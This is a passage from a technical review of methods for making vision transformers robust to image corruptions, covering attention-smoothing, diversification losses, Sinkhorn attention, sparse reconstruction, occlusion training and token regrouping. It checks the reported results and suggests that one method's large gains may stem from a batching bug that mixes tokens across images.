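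Guo and colleagues connect the larger gain from the middle and deep layers with the more severe overfocusing there, but there are also more of these layers. TAP in the first 30% of layers, about five, lowers mCE by 0.4 points, or 0.08 per layer. TAP in the other eleven lowers it by 1.1 points, or 0.10 per layer. Per layer, TAP therefore helps almost as much where there is little overfocusing to correct, which again fits a general smoothing effect. Comparing equal numbers of shallow and deep layers would be cleaner.

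The branch weights could add to this evidence. If TAP works by correcting overfocusing, the unchanged branch should dominate in the early layers and lose weight in the deeper ones. Guo and colleagues have released their code and pretrained models, so anyone could measure this without training a new model.

### Attention with TAP alone

TAP changes the attention maps as intended. In the last layer of FAN-B-Hybrid, tokens around the most important ones receive more weight, and Guo and colleagues report a similar spread in RVT-B. The map lists the tokens row by row, so a 3 by 3 cluster in the image appears as three narrow bands of columns, 14 columns apart.

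Guo and colleagues write that TAP eases overfocusing "to some extent" but that attention maps still shift visibly between clean and noisy images. Across the ImageNet validation set, attention is more stable than in the baseline, but training with ADL, the diversification loss, raises stability much further.

Clustered attention would tolerate small shifts better than large ones. If noise moves a single-token peak one step sideways, the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy rows is close to 0. If the weight is spread evenly over a 3 by 3 cluster and the cluster moves one step sideways, six of the nine tokens stay the same and the similarity is 0.67. Neighbouring tokens that have pooled the same inputs also carry similar content, so a small move should do little harm. When noise moves the peak to a distant part of the image, the clusters don't overlap and the similarity falls to about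 0 again. Spreading the weight over nine tokens gives little protection against this because their high scores all come from the same source.

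## The attention diversification loss

TAP works on the columns of an attention map, while Guo and colleagues' second remedy, the attention diversification loss (ADL), works on the rows. ADL is a training penalty that grows as the rows become more alike. Because it applies only during training, it does not increase the finished model's size or the computation needed to run it.

### Computing the loss

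The calculation starts with the attention map of one layer. Any entry below a cutoff of τ/N becomes zero, where N is the number of tokens and τ is a constant that Guo and colleagues set to 2. A uniform row has entries of 1/N, so an entry survives only if it is at least twice that size, or about 1% for 196 tokens. If Âᵢ is row i after this step, the average row is

Ā = (1/N) Σᵢ Âᵢ

and the layer's loss is the mean cosine similarity between the rows and this average:

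L_layer = (1/N) Σᵢ (Âᵢ · Ā) / (‖Âᵢ‖ ‖Ā‖)

L_ADL is the mean of L_layer over all layers. Training then minimises

L = L_CE + λ L_ADL

where L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its default is 1.

With four tokens and τ = 2, the cutoff is 0.5. The table follows one such map through the steps.

| Row | Attention weights | After the cutoff | Similarity to the average row |
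|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.7, 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.38 |

The average row is (0.325, 0, 0.175, 0.15) and the loss is 0.61. Rows 1 and 2 rely on the same token, which makes them the most similar to the average and the main source of the penalty.

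### The cutoff and the average row

Softmax never produces an exact zero, so two rows that focus on different tokens still overlap in their many small weights. If each row puts 5% of its weight on a token of its own, about ten times the uniform share, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 195, their cosine similarity is 0.71, almost all of it from the small weights. The 1% cutoff removes these weights, and the similarity drops to 0. The cutoff makes less difference for rows with sharper peaks. With 20% on one token each, the similarity is only 0.11 before the cutoff.

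Comparing each row with the average row takes less computation than comparing every pair of rows. For a map with 196 rows, it takes 196 cosines instead of 19,110. For a street scene with 8,192 tokens, it takes 8,192 instead of 33.5 million.

Guo and colleagues describe this as an approximation, and it is a good one. If all the thresholded rows have the same length, the loss equals the square root of the mean cosine over all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. If each row is scaled to length 1 and m is the mean of the scaled rows, the average cosine between the rows and m is the length of m, and the square of that length is the mean cosine over all pairs. Lowering the loss therefore also lowers the pairwise similarity. When the lengths differ, rows with concentrated attention are longer and have more weight in the average.

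### Extreme cases

If all rows are identical, each one equals the average and the loss is 1. The opposite extreme is a map in which every row attends to one token and no two rows choose the same one. The average row then has N entries of 1/N, so its length is 1/√N. Each row has length 1 and a dot product of 1/N with the average, which gives

(1/N) / (1 × 1/√N) = 1/√N

That is 0.5 for four tokens and 1/14, or about 0.07, for 196. No map whose surviving rows have equal lengths can score lower.

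Every one-to-one attention map reaches this minimum, including the diagonal one. The loss depends only on how much the rows overlap, so it would be the same if each token attended to its right-hand neighbour or to the patch in the mirror position. The formula therefore doesn't explain why trained models end up with a diagonal map. This is probably because a token's query and key come from the same vector, which makes attending to itself easy to learn, while moving information between fixed positions would seldom help classification.

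The same calculation covers rows that spread their weight. If each row divides its weight evenly over m tokens, and every token receives the same total, the loss is √(m/N) as long as the weights stay above the cutoff:

| Attention map for 196 tokens, τ = 2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Each row attends to one token of its own | 0.07 |
| Each row covers a 3 by 3 neighbourhood (ignoring image edges) | 0.21 |
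| Each row covers 49 tokens | 0.50 |
| Each row covers 98 tokens | 0.71 |
| All rows cover the same five tokens | 1 |
| All rows are uniform | 0/0 |

Over the first four lines, the loss rises as rows become broader. ADL therefore does not penalise a row for relying on very few tokens, which is half of the informal definition of overfocusing. Narrowing a row's focus can reduce the penalty, provided its attention falls on a different token from the other rows.

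The last line results from the cutoff. Every entry of a uniform row is 1/N, below the cutoff of 2/N, so the whole row becomes zero and its cosine is undefined. Guo and colleagues released their implementation in PyTorch, whose built-in cosine function returns 0 when one of the vectors is zero. Under that convention, a fully uniform map would have a loss of 0, lower than a diagonal map's, even though its rows are identical. At τ = 1, the entries would just meet the cutoff and the same map would have a loss of 1. A row whose entries all fall below the cutoff also gets no gradient from ADL, so the loss can't change it.

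Trained models fall between these extremes. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured the quantity separately for each head of small vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes. It averaged 0.58 in models trained from scratch, 0.47 in a network pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches, and 0.51 in models fine-tuned from that network. If the rows are about equally long, these values correspond to average pairwise similarities of roughly 0.34, 0.22 and 0.26.

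### One map per head or one per layer

The published formula has no index for heads, and it matters whether the loss is applied to each head or to their average. Ponnock reports that the released code averages the heads of a layer, then applies the loss to the averaged map.

When the loss is computed on the attention map averaged over heads, a couple of diagonal heads can hide a good deal of overfocusing in the others. Suppose two of a layer's eight heads are perfectly diagonal, and each of the other six puts 30% of every row on one column, a different one for each head, and spreads the rest evenly. Computed separately for each head, the loss is 1 for those six and 0.07 for the two diagonal heads, with a mean of 0.77. In the averaged map, the diagonal holds about 25% of each row and the six columns about 4% each, and the loss is only 0.37.

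Averaging the attention maps across heads also encourages the heads to focus on different tokens. If all eight heads give 4% of every row to the same token, that token's column in the averaged map is 4%. If they focus on eight different tokens, each of those columns is only about 0.9%, which is below the cutoff.

### Results on FAN-B-Hybrid

With ADL alone, at τ = 2 and λ = 1, FAN-B-Hybrid's mCE fell from 46.1 to 44.4 and its clean accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.0%. This is about 1.3 more correct answers per hundred corrupted images, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrowed by about 1.2 points, twice as much as with TAP. ADL's benefit is therefore more specific to corruption than TAP's. ADL also lowered the error on the four blur types by about a point on average, which TAP did not improve, so smoothing can't fully explain ADL's benefit.

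Guo and colleagues then varied the cutoff:

| τ | Cutoff for 196 tokens | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ADL | – | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 83.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 84.0 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 83.9 | 45.8 |

They label the baseline column "0", and its scores are exactly those of the model without ADL. A model trained with ADL but no cutoff would be different, and they don't report results for one. They justify the cutoff with the background argument above and the drop from τ = 2 to τ = 1.

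The gain is sensitive to τ, falling by 1.1 of its 1.7 points when τ rises from 2 to 3. A higher cutoff lets shared columns hold more weight unpenalised, but the strong columns in an overfocused map are far above 2.6%, so this doesn't easily explain so large a drop. Larger cutoffs also remove more entire rows, especially after the heads have been averaged, and those rows no longer contribute to training. Chance may play a part as well, since the table has one result per setting. All four settings beat the baseline, by 0.9 points on average, which is a safer estimate of the benefit than the best result. The printed scores also differ slightly, with one table in the supplement by Guo and colleagues listing the ADL model's mCE as 44.1 instead of 44.4.

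Guo and colleagues tried λ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, without TAP. The mCE improved up to 1 and then got markedly worse at 10. They suggest that too strong a penalty interferes with the classification loss, and the size of the terms supports this. Cross-entropy for 1,000 classes starts at about 6.9 and falls as the model learns, whereas ADL can never exceed 1, so it is a modest extra term when λ = 1. At λ = 10, the model could lower its total loss by up to 9 points by rearranging its attention, which is more than it could by learning to classify. They compared the settings on ImageNet-C itself, as they did for the number of TAP branches, so the chosen values are somewhat tuned to the benchmark.

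Using both remedies lowers mCE to 43.7 and raises clean accuracy to 84.3%. The 2.4-point drop in mCE is slightly less than the 2.9-point sum of their separate gains, so their effects partly overlap.

### The diagonal pattern

Training with ADL replaces the vertical lines in FAN's last layer with a diagonal, so each token attends mostly to itself and a little to the rest. When Guo and colleagues combined ADL with TAP, the diagonal widened into a band of nearby tokens in every layer they visualized, from the first to the sixteenth. The two methods have opposing effects here, since the table of extreme cases gives a 3 by 3 neighbourhood three times the loss of a strict diagonal.

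The diagonal may account for part of ADL's large gain in attention stability, since any two diagonal maps are alike.

Averaging the attention maps over heads hides differences between the heads. In the last layer of the model with both remedies, two of the eight heads have diagonal attention maps, and the other six spread their attention over the whole image, each in its own pattern. Guo and colleagues interpret the diagonal heads as local filters and the rest as global ones. A loss on head-averaged maps would favour this arrangement, since two diagonal heads are enough to produce a strong diagonal in the average.

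The average cosine similarity between two heads in the same layer also fell, from 0.63 to 0.27. Some of that fall comes from the diagonal heads. Eight heads make 28 pairs, 12 of which match a diagonal head with a global one. If the similarity of those 12 dropped to 0, the two diagonal heads matched each other perfectly and the other 15 pairs stayed at 0.63, the average would be 0.37. The measured average is lower, so the six global heads must also have become less alike, if the last layer is typical. Guo and colleagues report this figure only for TAP and ADL together, so how much of the fall comes from ADL is unknown.

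### Residual connections and weaker mixing

Guo and colleagues compare the diagonal to a residual connection, where a layer adds its output to its input and so only needs to learn the change. They suggest that a token is harder to disturb through other tokens if it keeps most of its own information, and that the model can still build useful features because small contributions from other tokens add up over many layers.

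The comparison has a weakness, which is that the transformer already has residual connections. With W standing for a head's value and output matrices, the layer computes

xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

When attention is perfectly diagonal, this becomes xᵢ + W xᵢ. The first term already preserves the token, and the second is a linear transformation of the same token, which the small two-layer network that follows could compute anyway. A fully diagonal head therefore doesn't move information between patches, which is the one thing self-attention does that the rest of a plain transformer block doesn't.

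How much a model loses depends on how strong the diagonal is. As a rough estimate, suppose the existing token and the attention output count equally in each layer, and each row keeps a share a of its weight on its own token. The part of a token that has never left its own position after 16 layers is then ((1 + a)/2)¹⁶:

| Weight each token keeps on itself | Its own share after 16 layers |
|---|---|
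| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% |

Guo and colleagues argue that stacking layers makes up for weak mixing. It does when the diagonal holds 90% of the attention weight, but hardly at 99%, and they don't report how much it holds in their models.

FAN-B-Hybrid can also tolerate less mixing because its early convolutions mix neighbouring patches before attention begins, and its class token still gathers information from all patches at the top of the network. Its unchanged clean accuracy shows that it tolerates diagonal attention on ImageNet. In a plain DeiT, a class token that attended only to itself would give the classifier no information about the image. The class token is only one row of 197, though, so the classification loss should easily outweigh the penalty on it. Guo and colleagues tested DeiT with TAP and ADL combined, but tested ADL alone only on FAN and RVT, both of which contain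 convolutions.

The shared columns that ADL removes may also have been useful. If they broadcast a common vector to all tokens, as some deep sinks in DINOv2 do, the model must distribute that information another way, which came with lower accuracy in one of Fesser and colleagues' experiments. FAN's accuracy didn't fall, perhaps because its six global heads can still distribute shared information, or because the removed columns carried none.

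### An independent test of the loss

Ponnock applied ADL separately to each head while training small vision transformers to copy a teacher's attention maps. Raising λ from 0.1 to 3 steadily lowered the similarity between rows, by 0.025 at the strongest setting, from a starting value of about 0.47. The entropy of individual rows, which measures how concentrated they are, changed by at most 0.015, compared with a difference of 0.53 between these models and fine-tuned ones. The models that copied the teacher had both the most concentrated and the least similar rows. Overfocusing thus combines concentration within rows and similarity between rows, which can vary separately, and ADL acts on the similarity.

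ADL did not detectably improve robustness. Ponnock divided accuracy on four sets of unusual natural images, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, by accuracy on ordinary images, and compared models with equal clean accuracy. The average change in this ratio was within one percentage point at every λ. On ImageNet-C, models without ADL kept between 70.7% and 71.2% of their clean accuracy, while single runs with ADL kept 71.0% at λ = 1 and 69.5% at λ = 3.

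These results don't contradict the gains on FAN. With three training runs per setting, the uncertainty on each average was at least ±2.6 points, more than the entire effect Guo and colleagues report. The loss term that made the models copy their teacher had a weight of 36, and their maps stayed almost identical to the teacher's, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Under that constraint, ADL could change the attention only slightly, and a diagonal could not form. Stability between clean and corrupted maps fell by 0.004 at λ = 3, whereas it rose sharply in FAN, where ADL could reshape the whole map.

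## Other ways to steady attention: new normalisations, occlusion training and token regrouping

TAP and ADL both keep softmax. Other researchers have changed softmax itself, trained models to handle covered patches, or regrouped the tokens inside already trained models. Their reported gains range from a fraction of a point of mCE to more than 20 points, and the largest are probably an artefact of the test code.

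### Softening softmax

The temperature that Gu and colleagues used against optimised patches, a defence they call smoothed attention, is a number T greater than 1 that divides every score before softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ / T)

Here Zᵢⱼ is the usual scaled score between tokens i and j. If one token scores 8 and the other 195 score 0, a temperature of 1.3, the highest value tested, lowers that token's weight from 94% to 71%.

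They argue that smoothing brings the output of a captured row closer to its clean value. This is plausible when the attacked patch holds nearly all the weight, because smoothing returns some of it to the other patches. It can't be true of every image, since an undamaged image already gives the clean output and smoothing moves the output away from it. The defence worked on DeiT and on LeViT, a hybrid of convolutions and attention. It added little to Swin, where one patch can reach only the tokens in its own window.

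A temperature also does not change the order of the scores in each row. If every row scores the same token highest, that token still gets the largest weight in every row, and the vertical line in the map only becomes paler.

### Making the columns sum to 1

Doubly stochastic attention requires each column of the attention map, as well as each row, to sum to 1. In a map of 196 tokens, a token can therefore receive all the attention from one row or about 0.5% from every row, but not 30% from every row.

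Sinkhorn's algorithm produces such a map by repeatedly dividing each row by its total, then each column by its total. The row step alone is ordinary softmax. The table shows one row step and one column step applied to a three-token map in which every row gives the most weight to the first token.

| | e to the power of each score | After the row step | After the column step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6, 2, 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.50 |
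| Row 2 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Row 3 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.17, 0.25 |
| Column totals | 20, 6, 4 | 2.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 |

The column step changes the row sums to 1.13, 1.05 and 0.82, so the algorithm repeats. Another row step brings the column sums to 1.04, 0.97 and 0.99, and later steps bring the sums closer to 1. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026), which uses this kind of attention for text and images, reports that its maps become effectively doubly stochastic after 50 iterations.

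Under softmax, the first token received two thirds of the attention weight in the average row. It now receives one third, and row 1 gives the most weight to the third token, which gets less weight in the other rows. Each row ends up weighted towards tokens that are relatively stronger in that row than in the others.

Each entry of the finished map is e raised to the sum of its score, a constant for its row and a constant for its column. If noise adds the same amount to one token's score in every row, the column constant cancels the change completely. Under softmax, the same noise would darken or fade the whole column. In practice, noise in a key changes each row's score by a different amount, because the change is the dot product of the noise with that row's query. Only the part of the change that all rows share cancels, but that is the part that moves vertical lines.

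The constraint also has drawbacks. If all the rows have identical scores, the attention map is uniform, and the head averages every token, including the noisy ones. A head with nothing to add can no longer put its spare weight on an empty sink, because each column must sum to 1 across all 196 rows. If the sinks in a model are harmless, preventing them could push that weight onto patches that do affect the output.

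### Five kinds of attention in fog

*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares doubly stochastic attention with softmax and three other variants. Sigmoid attention passes each score through its own sigmoid, so tokens don't compete and a row need not sum to 1. Linear attention replaces softmax with a simple positive function that avoids building the full attention map. Cosine attention scores a query and key by the angle between them, so a key with a large norm has no advantage.

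They trained seven-layer vision transformers from scratch on three small datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here at 224 by 224 pixels. They first used Gaussian noise, but it barely separated the five mechanisms, so they switched to fog and tuned its severity until accuracy dropped noticeably.

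The table covers models trained on clean images. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy on foggy images, and foggy accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Attention | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.6, 67.0, 75.6 | 65.0, 33.5, 51.5 | 77.0, 63.0, 81.8 |
| Sigmoid | 87.3, 61.5, 70.4 | 57.5, 24.0, 41.7 | 68.0, 49.0, 72.1 |
| Linear | 89.1, 68.0, 76.3 | 55.0, 21.5, 39.1 | 76.0, 58.0, 76.3 |
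| Cosine | 88.9, 64.0, 72.0 | 62.0, 32.0, 51.6 | 75.2, 56.0, 74.5 |
| Doubly stochastic | 88.0, 67.2, 76.4 | 59.2, 29.0, 49.0 | 75.3, 63.5, 84.3 |

(For sigmoid attention on CIFAR-10, the paper prints a share of 71.3%, but 61.5 divided by 87.3 is 70.4%.)

On foggy images, doubly stochastic attention is more accurate than softmax by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Imagenette, but less accurate by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 lead is 20 of 10,000 test images, with one training run per setting, and linear attention scored even higher. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues still call doubly stochastic attention the most robust of the five attention mechanisms, because they judge robustness by the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps.

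A model can also raise this share by doing worse on clean images. On CIFAR-100, cosine attention keeps 51.6% of its clean accuracy and softmax keeps 51.5%, but softmax is the better choice because its accuracy on the foggy images is 1.5 points higher.

Doubly stochastic attention did better when the training images were also foggy. On foggy test images, it reached 84.0% accuracy against 81.5% for softmax on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% against 73.0% on Imagenette, but 48.5% against 52.0% on CIFAR-100. These models had already seen fog, so the results measure how well they learn from foggy images and are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar corruptions. Linear attention's accuracy fell to 1.0% on CIFAR-10 after training on fog. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so this looks like a failed run or a reporting error.

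Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues also tuned each model separately, so the models differ in more than their attention. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic model has tokens twice as long as the softmax model's and much wider two-layer networks. Its layers hold about 50 million weights, judging from the listed sizes, compared with about 6 million for the softmax model. Its half-point lead is therefore poor evidence that doubly stochastic attention is better. The CIFAR-100 models are the best matched, with the same width, heads, batch size and learning rate, and there softmax does clearly better on both clean and foggy images.

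The Sinkhorn settings add another complication. The models ran at most 20 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 6 on the other datasets, so their attention columns may have summed only roughly to 1. They also divided the scores by a parameter ε, set to 2, 1 and 0.2 on the three datasets, which acts as a temperature.

The result for Gaussian noise is the most relevant to overfocusing, though the paper reports it in only one sentence. Doubly stochastic attention rules out shared columns, so it should have outperformed the other variants under noise if those columns were a major cause of errors. It did not, but Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues published no attention maps, and their small models, trained on tiny images, may never have overfocused. Sigmoid attention, which removes the sum-to-1 rule that the usual explanation of sinks depends on, was the weakest of the five on foggy CIFAR-10 and Imagenette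 images.

### Attention as sparse reconstruction

VARS, by Shi and colleagues, replaces the single weighted average of self-attention with a short optimisation. It takes the layer's input x and a dictionary P, whose columns are templates, or patterns spread over the positions in the image. It then looks for a code u that rebuilds the input from a few of these templates:

minimise ½‖Pu − x‖² + λ‖u‖₁

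The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in u, which penalises the use of many templates. The layer outputs Pu + x.

VARS starts from u = Pᵀx, which measures how well each template matches the input, and repeats the update

u ← S(u − (PᵀPu − Pᵀx) / L)

where L is the largest singular value of PᵀP. The function S moves every entry towards zero by λ/L and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. If the templates have length 1 and don't overlap, the update simply trims the matches. With λ = 0.3, matches of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2 become 1.7, 0.2 and 0. If templates do overlap, the term PᵀPu reduces each template's response by whatever the other active templates already explain, so similar templates compete. Shi and colleagues intend the strongest objects to survive this competition while noise and clutter drop out.

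They present self-attention as a special case with one update, no competition and no sparsity penalty. To derive this, they first simplify self-attention by using the same learned matrix for queries and keys and removing the value matrix and the normalisation. The comparison therefore leaves out softmax's sum-to-1 rule, which is the source of competition between tokens in the usual account of overfocusing.

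VARS comes in three versions. VARS-S learns one fixed dictionary for all images, VARS-D computes the dictionary from each image, and VARS-SD uses both. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by mCE. Stars mark Shi and colleagues' modified baselines. GFNet mixes tokens without self-attention.

| Token mixing | DeiT* | GFNet* | RVT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 74.7%, 67.0 | 74.6%, 65.9 | 77.6%, 60.4 |
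| VARS-S | 73.7%, 69.8 | 74.1%, 63.5 | 76.8%, 61.8 |
| VARS-D | 75.6%, 64.9 | 77.8%, 58.6 | 78.2%, 58.7 |
| VARS-SD | 76.5%, 62.5 | 78.2%, 57.4 | 78.4%, 58.3 |

On DeiT*, VARS-SD lowers mCE by 4.5 points, which means the model correctly classifies about 3.6 more of every hundred corrupted images. It also raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points, so half of the gain on corrupted images reflects a better model overall. GFNet* gains most, but VARS-SD also raises GFNet*'s computation by almost half and its parameters from 7.5 to 10.4 million.

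The gain on RVT* is harder to interpret, because that baseline approximates self-attention and is weaker than the original RVT as a result. The original scores 78.4% and 58.2, almost exactly the same as VARS-SD. VARS therefore recovers what the approximation lost but doesn't improve on the original RVT, which researchers would otherwise use.

Shi and colleagues chose three updates, which did about as well as five and better than one or seven. Changing λ had little effect, so the strength of the sparsity penalty appears to matter less than the repeated updating.

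All three versions of VARS also had better attention maps than RVT*, both for separating objects from the background in PASCAL VOC photographs and for matching records of where people look in an image. VARS-S matched human gaze best, scoring 0.737 against 0.502 for RVT*, and had the lowest rate of background marked as object, at 23.1% against 49.4%. Despite its better attention maps, VARS-S had a worse mCE than RVT* on corrupted images.

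### Training against covered patches

RSPC (reducing sensitivity to patch corruptions) does not change the attention formula. Guo and colleagues train a classifier to produce nearly the same internal features whether or not noise covers a tenth of the image, and they train a second, much smaller network to choose the patches where the noise does the most harm.

The small network consists of a convolution that reads one patch at a time, a fully connected layer and a threshold that selects the top 10% of patches. A threshold has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the threshold when it passes the gradient back. Random noise replaces the selected patches, giving a covered image x̂. The alignment loss is the average distance between the clean and covered features over the L layers:

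L_align(x, x̂) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x̂)‖

where Fₗ(x) is the output of layer l. The two networks then pull in opposite directions:

min over F, max over C, of L_CE(x) + λ L_align(x, x̂)

F is the classifier, C is the small network and λ is 0.005. Each training step updates F's weights to classify the clean image correctly and reduce the distance between the features, and updates C's weights to increase that distance. F could make the distance zero by giving every image the same features, but the classification loss prevents this. The distance is between features instead of attention maps, so reducing it steadies attention only indirectly.

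This resembles adversarial training, which also trains a classifier on the inputs it handles worst. Adversarial training optimises individual pixels with repeated passes through the full model, whereas C needs one pass through a small network. Guo and colleagues report that C runs about 80 times as fast as even a single-step attack. The classifier still has to process both the clean and the covered image.

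On FAN-B-Hybrid, they separated the effect of covering patches from the effects of alignment and of choosing the patches:

| Training of FAN-B-Hybrid | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| Clean and covered images, no alignment | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| Alignment, random patches | 84.1 | 45.6 |
| Alignment, patches chosen by C | 84.2 | 44.5 |

Covering random patches and aligning the features gains only half a point. Choosing the patches with C gains another 1.1 points, so most of the benefit depends on finding the damaging patches. In the examples that Guo and colleagues show, C tends to cover the key part of an object, such as a dog's eyes. The table doesn't include training on C's patches without alignment, so we can't tell from it whether hard examples are enough on their own.

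The full method lowers mCE by 1.6 points, or about 1.3 more correct answers per hundred corrupted images, and raises clean accuracy by 0.3 points. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrows by about one point, a little less than with ADL, which reached an mCE of 44.4 from the same baseline.

Guo and colleagues also averaged the errors over the 12 ImageNet-C corruption types other than noise, since training on patches of noise might help mainly with noise. On these 12 types, FAN-B-Hybrid's average error falls from 48.1 to 46.8. Judging from this average and the one over all 15 types, the error falls by an average of about 2.8 points on the three noise types and 1.3 on the others, so the others account for about two thirds of the total gain. RVT-Ti improves less on the noise types than on the rest.

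Guo, Stutz and Schiele tested two simpler versions of RSPC on RVT-B in *Supplementary for “Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers”*. The full method lowers the model's mCE from 46.8 to 45.7. Dropping the chosen patches instead of covering them with noise gives 46.3, and training C to raise the classification loss instead of the feature distance gives 46.2. Each simpler version loses about half the gain. The researchers tuned the 10% ratio and λ on CIFAR-10 and reused them on ImageNet, so RSPC's settings fit ImageNet-C less closely than those of TAP and ADL, which they chose on ImageNet-C.

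RSPC makes attention much steadier. In the example image where covering patches reduced RVT-Ti's attention stability to 0.43, the RSPC version scores 0.91, and scores are also generally higher across the ImageNet validation set. However, the test used the same kind of damage as the training. Guo and colleagues don't report attention stability under ImageNet-C's corruptions, so these measurements can't link the steadier attention to the lower mCE.

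Accuracy on covered images improves much less. The table shows the effect of covering 10% of the patches, chosen either at random or by C.

| Covered patches | RVT-B (%) | RVT-B with RSPC (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid with RSPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Random | 71.4 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| Chosen by C | 61.4 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 65.2 |

When random patches are covered, RVT-B loses 11.2 points without RSPC and 9.2 with it, and FAN-B-Hybrid loses 10.2 without it and 9.0 with it. More than four fifths of the loss remains in both models, even though RSPC trains for this task. If RVT-B's attention steadies as much as RVT-Ti's does, most of the loss must come from something other than unstable attention, perhaps from the missing parts of the image.

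### Regrouping tokens in a trained model

SATA, by Nikzad and colleagues, needs no training. It sits between the self-attention step and the two-layer network in the last four blocks of an already trained DeiT-B, and it selects which tokens that network processes.

It borrows its score from geography, where Moran's I measures whether nearby places have similar values. SATA averages the entries of each patch token to get one number, then standardises these numbers across the image by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. If zᵢ is the result for token i and A is the attention map, the score is

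Iᵢ = zᵢ Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ zⱼ

The sum covers the tokens j that attend to token i, weighted by how strongly they attend to it. A token gets a high score if its value lies on the same side of the mean as theirs and a negative score if it lies on the opposite side. SATA then standardises the scores as well.

Oddly for a study of overfocusing, the formula can't detect overfocusing as such. If every row gives token i the same weight, the sum is that weight times the total of all the z values, which is zero. A perfectly even vertical line therefore scores zero however dark it is.

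SATA sends tokens whose standardised score lies within a band around the mean straight to the two-layer network. The band extends above and below the mean by the absolute value of the median score, so one edge is always the median and about half the tokens must fall outside. SATA divides these outlying tokens into two groups, matches each token in the first group with its most similar token in the second, and averages the matches. The averaged tokens go through the network, while the first group skips it and rejoins them afterwards to restore the original number of tokens. This reduces DeiT-B's operation count from 17.6 to 15.9 billion.

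The reported accuracy gains are enormous:

| Model | Clean accuracy before (%) | After (%) | mCE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.2 | 86.5 | 71.1 | 51.1 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 89.3 | 54.6 | 33.8 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 93.9 | 48.5 | 28.7 |

Nikzad and colleagues report 94.9% clean accuracy and an mCE of 13.6 for SATA applied to a ViT-Base. RSPC, TAP and ADL all retrain the model and lower mCE by one to three points. SATA keeps every trained weight, including the classifier's, and averages some tokens, yet it lowers mCE by about 20 points. With SATA, the smallest DeiT, which has 5.7 million parameters, also has higher clean accuracy than every larger model in this report's earlier comparison.

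### Tokens that cross between images

Nikzad and colleagues published SATA at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They printed the PyTorch code in a supplement and invited readers to check the results. One step in the code can move tokens from one image to another.

The step is needed because a model processes images in batches, which must be rectangular arrays, but each image has a different number of tokens inside the band. The code counts these tokens over the whole batch and drops a few so that the total divides evenly by the number of images. It then joins the remaining tokens into one sequence and splits it into equal pieces, one for each image.

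The pieces are the right size but may contain tokens from another image. Suppose a batch has two images, and the code keeps tokens a, b and c from the first and token d from the second. Each image receives two of the four tokens, so the first gets a and b, and the second gets c and d, although c belongs to the first image. The code cuts the outlying tokens the same way.

These errors add up in a larger batch. Nikzad and colleagues evaluated 256 images at a time. If the number of kept tokens varied independently between images with a standard deviation of 10, the cuts halfway through the batch would typically be off by about 80 tokens. An image keeps about 98 tokens at most, so many images in the middle of the batch would receive mostly their neighbours' tokens. Each image keeps its own class token, but in the next block that token attends to whatever patch tokens are now in its row of the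 batch.

The effect of this on accuracy depends on the order of the images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, and PyTorch's standard folder loader returns them class by class by default. Without shuffling, a batch of 256 would cover about five classes, and an image's neighbours would usually belong to its own class. The classifier would then be pooling evidence from several photographs of that class, which could easily produce gains of this size. The printed code doesn't include the loader, so the order is unknown.

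An ablation on DeiT-B fits this explanation. When Nikzad and colleagues merged tokens without first splitting them by score, accuracy was 84.4%, only 2.4 points above the baseline. Without the split, every image has the same number of tokens, and none can cross between images. Every version with a split scored between 92.3% and 93.9%. The split could also be useful in itself, but the large gain appears only in the versions where tokens could cross.

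Evaluating one image at a time would settle the matter, because there would be no other images in the batch to borrow tokens from. Shuffling the validation set would also help, since borrowed tokens would then usually come from the wrong class and lower the accuracy. Neither test requires any training. A short search found no independent reproduction, correction or published discussion of the code, and the repository's code may differ from the printed version. Until someone runs such a test, SATA's results shouldn't count as evidence that regrouping tokens improves robustness.

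### Choosing which tokens take part

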